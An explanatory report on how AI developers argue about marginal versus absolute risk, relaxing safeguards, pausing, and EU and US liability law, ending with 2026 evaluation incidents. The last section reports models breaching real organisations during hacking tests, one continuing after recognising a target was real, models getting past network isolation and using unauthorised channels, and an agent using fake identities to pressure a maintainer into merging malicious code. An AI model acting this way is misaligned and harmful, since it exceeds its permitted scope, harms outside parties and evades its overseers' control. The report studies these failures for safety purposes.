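Even a perfect comparison of two models cannot show whether relaxing one model's safeguards is harmless. For misuse, that depends on what misusers do when the model refuses their requests.

Consider 100 people a year who want help with the same attack. The rival's safeguards let half of them through, and the developer's let 5% through. If everyone already uses the rival's model, 50 people get help whether or not the developer relaxes, and its stricter safeguards have achieved nothing. But suppose 40 of them use only the developer's model, because it is better known or they don't realise that the rival's would help. The number who get help is then

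60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.05 = 32

If the developer relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, the number rises by 56% to 50. Some misusers may also find it hard to switch, particularly if they have to download and run the rival's model themselves. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases but not all, and they question whether misusers know which model is the most dangerous.

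The argument also assumes that a second poorly protected model is of no extra use to someone who already has one. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, because models have different strengths. A misuser might use one model to plan an attack and another to write the software for it. Two models with the same average score on a test of dangerous capabilities could still help with different parts of the same project, so equal scores would not show that the second adds nothing.

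Accidents work differently, because people who are harmed by one model do not go looking for another. The risk that a model gives bad medical advice or worsens someone's mental illness grows with the number of people who use it. In another invented example, a rival has 10 million users and causes 2 serious harms per million each year. The developer has 40 million users and causes 0.5 per million. Each company causes 20 harms, or 40 in total. If the developer matched its rival's standard, the total would be

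10 × 2 + 40 × 2 = 100

The developer would be no more dangerous per user than its rival, yet the number of harms would be two and a half times as high. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's would not prevent this, because a developer with 1.9 harms per million users would still be slightly safer than its rival, and there would be 96 harms in total. Only the separate condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase would rule the change out, and only if OpenAI considers the number of users as well as comparing models.

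The risk of losing control of AI systems also adds up. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost double. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might interact, for example by exchanging code, and become harder to control than any one of them alone. A developer therefore can't justify taking a 1% risk by showing that a rival is already taking one.

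The most awkward cases are those in which every company can truthfully say that its own contribution makes no difference. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. If only one mine protects him, exposure at the other four still makes him ill, so each mine can argue that its marginal risk is zero. He avoids the disease only if at least four of the five mines protect him.

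The example partly supports the developers, because a precaution that only one company takes may achieve nothing. But it also shows why a safety case should not consider only marginal risk. Five companies could each report in their safety cases that they had added nothing to the danger, although together they had caused all of it. A threshold for absolute risk, like the one Clymer and colleagues propose, avoids this problem.

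### Five small increases

A developer that updates its baseline after every release can increase the risk repeatedly while calling each increase small. If every release adds 10% to the risk at the time, the increases compound:

| Release | Increase over the latest baseline | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 10% | 61% |

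After five releases, the risk is 1.1⁵, or about 1.61, times the original. If it started at 0.07%, it would exceed the example threshold of 0.1% with the fourth release, although that release would look no worse than the three before it.

The releases could come from different companies. Five developers could each release one model, take the others' latest models as the baseline, and correctly report an increase of 10%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to such "risk creep".

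Better measurement is unlikely to reveal each step, because a 10% increase would be too small to detect given the uncertainty about how many people attempt misuse. Comparing against a fixed baseline helps because the increases add up until they are large enough to see. Anthropic's requirement to assess absolute risk in every report could have the same effect, if Anthropic keeps its method stable enough for readers to compare reports.

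A fixed baseline becomes harder to use over time, because by 2035 few people will be able to say with confidence what an attacker could have done with only the models of 2023. A developer could therefore report both how much a release changes today's risk and how much the risk has changed since a fixed date. It could also set a limit on the second figure in advance.

Risk can also rise abruptly. Suppose one developer relaxes its safeguards, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the total risk, and four others, whose frameworks allow them to respond, then do the same. The first decision has raised the total risk by 0.5 points, but the developer's analysis would have shown 0.1 because it treated the others' safeguards as fixed. An analyst who uses a post-AI baseline should therefore estimate how rivals will respond to the decision, as well as what they are already doing.

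OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival limits this race. If every developer followed it, none would become less careful than the least careful company. But that company would still set the standard for everyone, and the standard would fall again if an even less careful one appeared. The clause also has no rule for what happens to an adjustment once the rival improves. Any permission to relax should end when the rival's safeguards get better, which may take only weeks for a hosted model, so the reason to relax lasts only if the rival's model is open-weight.

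### If only one developer stops

The developers' best reply is that a company can't control the total risk by behaving well on its own. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the world could become less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

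Whether a lone pause backfires depends on how much the company's presence reduces the risk from everyone else. Let a be the risk from the company's own models, b the risk from its rivals while it keeps working, and d the amount by which the rivals' risk rises if it stops. The total is a + b if it continues and b + d if it stops, so stopping increases the total only if

d > a

If the company's models carry a risk of 0.3% and its rivals' carry 1%, its absence would have to raise the rivals' risk by more than 0.3 percentage points, to above 1.3%. That could happen if rivals depended heavily on its safety research or copied its safeguards. But the more dangerous its own models become, the more its presence has to reduce its rivals' risk to justify those models. Nobody has measured d, the change in rivals' risk if the company were absent, and it could be negative, because a strong competitor may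 also push its rivals to hurry.

Also, the argument is about stopping development, not weakening a safeguard. A company may be able to stay at the frontier while running good classifiers on its public models, even if they cost it some money. To justify removing them, it would have to show that this cost threatened its position, and that losing the position would do more harm than removing the classifiers.

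Critics add that a pause can change what others do. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic stopping because it could not make a model safe would be a credible signal of danger and might prompt governments to act. They argue that reporting an unacceptable risk while announcing plans to continue would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing more about their risks. If collective action is the problem, they say, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

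Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old one. The company had an incentive to claim that its added risk was small if it expected to use its escape clause, and to avoid giving a high capability rating if that could force it to pause. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would not keep. They still wanted more commitments that do not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of safety spending, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

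The dispute continued through the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post by thezvi, describes an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin's complaints included the abandoned commitments and Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological requests very aggressively. These are evidence that the company will make some sacrifices for safety, but they don't establish how much it would sacrifice if a rival were about to overtake it.

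Anthropic put the argument to a small test on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

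Amodei estimated that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A six-week pause would use up about half of a three-month lead, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers. A company near the front can therefore pause for a short time without letting the least careful developer take the lead, so the collective action argument does not justify refusing every pause. The argument is stronger against a year-long pause, which could use up even the longest of these leads.

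Developers can also try to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's earlier call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Each company would still need a way to check that the others had slowed down. Amodei's proposals for legislation include independent testing and evaluators inside the companies with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could compare two companies' models and safeguards without revealing either company's secrets to the other. A developer would then have better evidence for the first two of GovAI's steps, but someone would still have to work out how misusers, users and other developers would respond if it relaxed its safeguards.

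## What do laws say about harm that passes through someone else's act?

When someone misuses a product and hurts another person, a court may have to decide whether the maker should also pay. The decision often depends on whether the maker could have foreseen the misuse, and sometimes on whether a buyer altered the product first. Legislators are now also writing rules for AI developers. The European Union requires companies to analyse some kinds of misuse in advance and gives people injured by defective products a right to compensation. California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

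### When another person's act relieves the maker

In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Another person's act that comes between the failure and the injury is an intervening cause. If that act is so unexpected that the defendant should not be held responsible for the injury, it is a superseding cause, and the defendant is not liable.

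New York's highest court decided a case on each side of this line in 1980. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.*, a contractor was digging up a street to install a gas main and had put little more than a wooden barricade between the traffic and the workers. A driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure, drove through the barricade and hit a worker. Hot enamel from a nearby kettle then set the worker on fire. The contractor blamed the driver, but the court held the contractor liable because a proper barrier should have prevented the danger of a car entering the site. Liability did not require the contractor to foresee the seizure or the enamel.

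*Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* concerned a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate that kept the operator's hands away from the moving parts. The buyer cut a hole in the gate to suit its production process, and a 17-year-old operator injured his hand when he reached through the hole. The court ruled for the manufacturer because the buyer had destroyed a key safety feature, and said this applied "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

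Foreseeability therefore decided the first case but not the second. The contractor had never provided adequate protection, whereas Reed-Prentice had sold a machine with a working gate. The court reasoned that a manufacturer must design a reasonably safe product but need not make it impossible to abuse. Other American states let a jury consider whether the manufacturer should have expected the alteration.

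New York's courts have since limited the rule. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the buyer of a forklift had removed its overhead guard, but the manufacturer could not get the claim dismissed on that ground because there was evidence that it had designed the forklift to be usable without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), an employer had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and the court held that a manufacturer may still have a duty to warn people about using an altered machine. An AI developer that gives customers a switch to turn off a safety filter looks more like the forklift maker than like Reed-Prentice.

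A crime is more likely than carelessness to count as a superseding cause, but not every crime does. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a crime does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. A company that agrees to guard a warehouse and leaves it unlocked can't escape liability by blaming the thief. How far these rules apply to AI is uncertain, partly because American courts are still deciding when software counts as a product.

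### Foreseeable misuse in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Because the definition concerns what people are likely to do, the provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name) can't exclude an act just because the instructions forbid it.

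Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, Article 9 will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or grade exams, to estimate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers will also have to adopt measures against those risks and keep the analysis up to date throughout the system's life. Their instructions will have to describe any foreseeable misuse that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

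If a system ranks job applicants to support a human decision, a busy recruiter might still reject everyone below tenth place without reading their applications. The provider would have to consider this even if it told recruiters in the manual to read every application. It could respond by showing the applications in random order or by testing how often recruiters overrule the ranking.

The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. A safety case that measures absolute risk also includes risks that the provider can't reduce in these ways, since they may still be a reason not to release the system.

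Article 25 determines who has these duties when several companies are involved. A distributor, a customer or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

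A company that buys a general-purpose chatbot and turns it into a tool for grading exams must analyze the tool's foreseeable misuse. The original provider no longer has a provider's responsibilities for that system, but it must cooperate with the company, give it the necessary information and provide reasonable technical access. It does not have these duties if it clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one.

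Under this exception, prohibiting a use reduces a developer's legal duties even if customers ignore the prohibition and the risk does not fall. A developer that writes "not for grading exams" in its terms owes less help to a customer who grades exams anyway, and that customer may then know less about the model's weaknesses.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. This agreement would be a suitable place for a developer to list its assumptions of use, although the article does not mention them.

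### What the EU's code asks of frontier developers

General-purpose models have separate rules under the EU AI Act. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

Signatories must test a model under the conditions in which people are expected to use it, including the tools and scaffolding they will have. Testers must be able to draw out the model's capabilities as effectively as realistic misusers could. Safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model, for example by publishing its weights. This resembles the design basis threat for nuclear plants, which assumes the worst case up to a limit on the attacker's ability, except that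 here the developer works out the limit.

Under the code, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation no longer holds, for example because people have materially changed how they use the model or build it into other systems.

The customer may also take on duties for the altered model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this generally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so someone who makes a model much more dangerous with a little fine-tuning will usually not become responsible for it as a provider.

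The code also lets a developer do less work to assess a model if it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". The developer must know the reference model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards well, among other things, and have no reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. In practice, the developer's own earlier model is the easiest to use. This provision is much narrower than the clauses that let companies relax their safeguards because a rival's are weaker, since a badly protected rival model could not serve as the reference.

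### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation, which the AI Act does not. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, and the directive's introductory notes treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*.

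The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). AI developers often update their products, so some older systems may come under the new rules.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability "is not reduced or disallowed" when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. One of the introductory notes gives the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. The victim can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, who may then try to recover some of it from other liable companies. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the claim. A contract between the manufacturer and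 its customer can't reduce it.

The victim still has to show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. The European Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, referred to "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse". The final article mentions only use, but an introductory note includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a worker losing concentration or a child playing with the product. A user who spends weeks looking for a jailbreak does not easily fit that description. The victim might do better to argue that the safeguards were too weak for a product of that kind.

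Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. But they can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, or a missing safety update, within their control. Under the directive, being able to supply updates is enough to count as control. A developer that hosts its model, learns of a new jailbreak and does nothing for six months would therefore have difficulty defending itself by arguing that the model was safe when it was released.

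Many harms that would matter in a safety case are outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. If a cyberattack shuts down a thousand factories, the directive doesn't let their owners claim for the shutdown. Free and open-source software is also excluded if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity, so the directive's coverage of a model with published weights may depend on whether the company published them as part of its business.

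### Three American states, one definition

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), and Illinois with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims.

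All three laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
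- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore includes some harm that passes through another person's act, because the model only needs to contribute materially to a weapon that somebody else builds and releases. But under the wording on cyberattacks, a criminal who uses a model to find weaknesses and write malicious software, but directs each stage of the attack, is arguably providing meaningful human oversight. That would put the attack outside the definition even if it did $2 billion of damage, whereas a safety case for the same model would have to count it.

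The laws also exclude three sources of risk: lawful activity by the federal government; harm from combining the model with other software, if the model did not materially contribute; and information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". For information, at least, the laws therefore use something like the pre-AI baseline. This makes it harder for a developer to excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that competitors' models give it too, though the developer can still point to a textbook that contains the same information.

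### The clause that New York dropped

Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, harm that an intervening human inflicted counted as resulting from the developer's activities only if three conditions held. The activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the developer had to be able to prevent or reduce the harm by reasonable means. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes this as a narrower standard than California's.

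The amendment removed the clause when it repealed and replaced the earlier text. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the new text uses California's definition of catastrophic risk instead of New York's own term for serious harm. A developer can no longer leave a risk out of its assessment on the grounds that the misuse, though foreseeable, was not a probable consequence of releasing the model.

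The amendment took the intervening actor out of the definition of risk, where it had limited what developers had to consider. It also dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, so developers now have to assess more but are freer to decide what to do about it. The change to the definition makes little difference to who pays for harm, because the New York State Senate's text preserves a large developer's right to argue afterwards that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible.

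### Must developers disclose their assumptions?

None of the three laws requires a developer to list what its safety argument assumes about customers and users. The closest requirement is a transparency report, which a developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

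| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Harm through another person's act | can count | can count | can count |
| Intended uses and restrictions published | yes | yes | yes |
| Assumptions about outsiders published | not specifically | not specifically | not specifically |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
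| Yearly independent audit | no | no | from 2028 |

A published restriction does not show how much the developer relies on it. "Customers must run the safety filter" could be an extra precaution for a model that is safe without the filter, or it could be the only thing preventing a catastrophe. A reader of the transparency report might not be able to tell which, and the developer need not explain this in its summary of the risk assessment. Developers may also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

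Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers publish. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the mandatory independent audit as one of the main differences from the other two laws. The auditor sees unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. But the audit only covers whether the developer complied with the law, including whether it followed its own safety framework. If the framework relies on customers running a filter but doesn't commit the developer to checking that they do, the auditor could find full compliance even if half the customers had switched the filter off.

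The laws give developers two other reasons to be careful about assumptions. They prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that announced all its customers ran the filter, without ever checking, might struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. Large developers must also follow their own frameworks, so the state can enforce a voluntary promise to inspect customers every three months.

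### A customer switches off the filter

Suppose a developer supplies a model to a company that runs a chemistry tutor. The contract requires the company to install a filter that blocks answers about chemical weapons. The company removes the filter because it also blocks ordinary homework questions. A user then gets expert-level instructions from the tutor, makes a toxic gas and seriously injures 60 people. The developer's safety case had assumed that every customer would run the filter.

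Under New York's negligence rules, the victims would argue that the developer should have expected some customers to remove an annoying filter and some users to ask about weapons. Evidence that other customers had already removed the filter would help the victims. The developer would cite *Robinson* and argue that it had supplied a working safeguard, which the tutoring company removed. Its position would be weaker if it had designed the model to run without the filter, as in the forklift case, or had never explained what the filter was for. A court would also have to decide whether the user's crime was a superseding cause.

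In the EU, the victims could claim against the tutoring company as the manufacturer of the tutor. The model is a component, and its developer is liable only if the model itself was defective and made the tutor defective. The developer has a defence if the defect was due to the tutor's design, and running the model without its filter seems to be a design decision by the tutoring company. The victims could reply that the model is less safe than people are entitled to expect if it explains how to make chemical weapons whenever one filter is missing.

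If the court agreed with them, the developer could not reduce its liability by blaming the tutoring company or the criminal. If each victim were entitled to €100,000, or €6 million in total, and the tutoring company had only €1 million, the victims could recover the other €5 million from the developer. The developer's contract would entitle it to make a claim against the tutoring company, but the company would have no money left to pay it.

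Under the AI Act, the tutor would probably not be high-risk unless it also did something like grading its pupils. If it did, the tutoring company, as its provider, would have to analyse foreseeable misuse. The developer's duties would come from the rules for general-purpose models. If the developer had signed the code, the AI Office could ask whether it had tested the model without the filter, and when it learned that customers were removing the filter.

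Under the three American state laws, the example counts as a catastrophe because the model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon and more than 50 people were seriously injured. It would not meet the definition with 45 victims. The developer would have to report the incident, but the injuries alone would not put it in breach of any of the laws. It would be in breach if, for example, it had misled the public about the filter or, as a large developer, ignored its own framework. The tutoring company has no duties under these laws because it has not trained a frontier model.

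The New York and Illinois laws do not allow victims to sue for violations, but they leave other rights to sue intact. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

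### Why fault and risk diverge

A court decides after an injury whether it is fair to make a particular company pay, but a safety case has to count the harm no matter who is to blame, as safety cases for automated vehicles do.

The difference can be large enough to change a decision about release. In this invented example, a developer has estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophe from each of three causes:

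| Cause of the catastrophe | Yearly chance | Would the developer be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails in normal use | 0.02% | probably |
| A customer removes a required safeguard | 0.05% | doubtful |
| A criminal gets past good safeguards | 0.04% | doubtful |
| Total | 0.11% | |

The total is above the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues propose as an example. A developer that counted only the harm it expected to be liable for would report 0.02% and release the model.

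Courts have good reasons not to hold a developer responsible for everything. If the developer always had to pay when customers removed safeguards, customers would have less reason to keep them. The developer might also refuse to supply small companies it could not afford to supervise. A rule like the one in *Robinson* puts pressure on the company that decides whether the safeguard stays in place. But that pressure works only if the company expects to be caught and has enough money to pay. A tutoring company with €1 million, for example, can't lose more than that, however many people it endangers.

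The law can also be stricter than a safety case. Under the directive, a developer that took every reasonable precaution may still have to compensate a single person injured by a defective model. A safety case that covers only catastrophes would not count that injury.

A thorough risk assessment can weaken a developer's legal position. Suppose a developer sells a finished chemistry tutor, and a reseller disables its filter before selling it on. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then sells it also counts as a manufacturer. But if product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a change is substantial only if the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it. A developer that listed "reseller disables the filter" in its assessment may therefore find it harder to pass responsibility to the reseller. In an American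 negligence case, the victims could use the same entry as evidence that the developer foresaw the danger.

Leaving an obvious misuse off its list is unlikely to protect a developer, because a court can find that the developer should have foreseen it anyway. The directive also allows courts to order companies to disclose relevant evidence, and to presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. Emails in which engineers discussed the omitted misuse would look worse than listing it would have. Developers have a stronger incentive to omit unusual kinds of misuse, because a court might accept that nobody could have foreseen them. Legislators could weaken this incentive by requiring developers to record their assumptions about outsiders and by preventing claimants from treating an honest record as an admission of fault.

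## What did the incidents of 2026 show about relying on test partners and outsiders?

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into the systems of outside organisations during safety tests. No user had misused the models, and no tester had told them to attack these organisations. In most cases, the developer had relied on a contractor to keep the test cut off from the internet.

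The tests measured hacking ability, typically by asking a model to find information hidden on a simulated network. Testers often switch off the filters that protect the public versions to learn what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that switching them off "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", so everyone outside the test depended on the containment.

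The incidents involved three test environments. The security company Irregular ran one for several developers, OpenAI ran its own, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the third.

| Whose models | Who ran the environment | Was open internet access intended? | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irregular | no | three organisations |
| OpenAI | Irregular | no | one website |
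| Meta | Irregular | no | one company |
| Google | Irregular | no | three companies |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | no | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | AISI | yes | software developers and online services, with no known harm |

### The tests at Irregular

In late July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. It found that its models had breached three organisations across six runs. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the breaches. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

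Anthropic had assumed that the test machines were offline and told the models so in its instructions. Irregular had assumed that the name of a fictional target company matched no real one. Both assumptions were wrong, and in four runs the model failed to reach the simulated company and attacked the real one instead. The matching name would have been harmless on a sealed network. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff normally check such names but missed this little-known website.

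The false assumption about isolation also weakened another safeguard, the models' own safety training. Because the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, they treated real systems as part of the exercise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that isolation fails in 1% of tests and that a model correctly told it is online attacks a real company 1% of the time, for a combined risk of 1 in 10,000. A model wrongly told it is offline might attack half the time, which would raise the risk to 1 in 200.

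The models also responded differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real but continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility and then concluded that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents, but they show that a developer can't assume one model will stop because another did.

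Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have revealed the problem. The six runs were about one in every 23,500, so a reviewer who read 10,000 transcripts at random would have had almost a two-in-three chance of missing all six. It would have been easier to check the machines before each run by having a program try to connect to an outside address. Such a check covers only the routes it tries, but Anthropic says careful validation of internet access would have helped expose the problem sooner.

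Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were again told there was no internet access, and one breached a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

Meta confirmed its incident in August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective, but it would not give NPR (2026) more details of what its model had done.

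Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular said it had notified the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google did not think it needed to announce the incidents, because Gemini had stopped in each case and the safety checks had worked as intended. But Gemini stopped only after entering the systems, so the isolation had already failed, and other developers using the same contractor needed to know that.

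### Who was responsible for isolation?

The accounts agree that Irregular ran the environment and that its machines had internet access the models were not supposed to have, but they differ on why the machines had it.

Meta blames Irregular. Anthropic describes a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and says it is approaching the fixes as if it were solely responsible. OpenAI refers to a misconfiguration without saying who caused it. Google says it worked with its partner on changes to the partner's testing processes. Irregular says internet access was "unintentionally made available", and plans a clearer process for agreeing with its customers on each test's setup and assumptions.

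A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that the evaluations typically had internet access. If so, correcting a setting would not be enough, because the companies had not agreed on what it should be.

The accounts also differ over the number of failures. Irregular says the problem came from a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that several incidents with a shared cause are still several incidents. The number matters because withdrawing one faulty scenario would not fix a problem that affected three.

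Irregular was responsible for building the isolation, but each developer had to make sure it worked before supplying a model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic lists checks that either company could have made, but does not say which company was supposed to make them. The companies could have followed the car industry's practice of writing down a condition and making somebody prove that it holds. For example, the contract could require Irregular to test for internet access before every run and send the developer the result. The schedule would have to allow time for this, because Irregular typically completes thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours.

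Sharing a contractor also made the developers' risks less independent than they might appear. Suppose four safety cases each give a 1% chance of an isolation failure. The chance of all four failures happening together would be 1 in 100 million if they were independent, but it could be close to 1% if all four developers use the same faulty environment. A regulator reading the safety cases separately might not notice the connection.

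### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had no part in the tests that led OpenAI's models to attack it in July. OpenAI had assumed that its test environment was "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software through an internal server.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got past these controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. They also communicated through channels OpenAI had not authorised. The internet connection at Irregular was already open, whereas here the models got past a barrier OpenAI had put in place.

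A developer tests a model's hacking ability because it does not know how capable the model is, but it needs a rough estimate of that ability to decide how strong the barrier must be. A cautious developer would design the barrier for a model considerably more capable than the last one it tested. It would also plan for the barrier to fail, since companies like Hugging Face cannot prepare for a test they don't know about.

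### The British institute's runs

In late July, AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, over 122 runs in total. It allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs (about 8%). These actions targeted real people and organisations, although AISI found no evidence that they caused harm.

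| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 8% average combines models with very different rates. It also does not reliably predict future tests, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. The 44 clean runs do not show that the other five models are safe, because even 44 independent clean runs would be compatible with a rate of almost 7%.

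Anthropic and OpenAI relied on AISI to contain their models, and AISI assumed that the agents would use the internet only to get what they needed for the task. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain what the agents could do online. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. AISI would have had to review its assumption if it had set an expiry date for it, like the limit on how long a nuclear waste site can rely on guards.

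The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers only on 28 July. Staff then contained the incident within about an hour.

### Why the maintainer's refusal is weak evidence

In the worst of these cases, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, who helps decide which changes the project accepts, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

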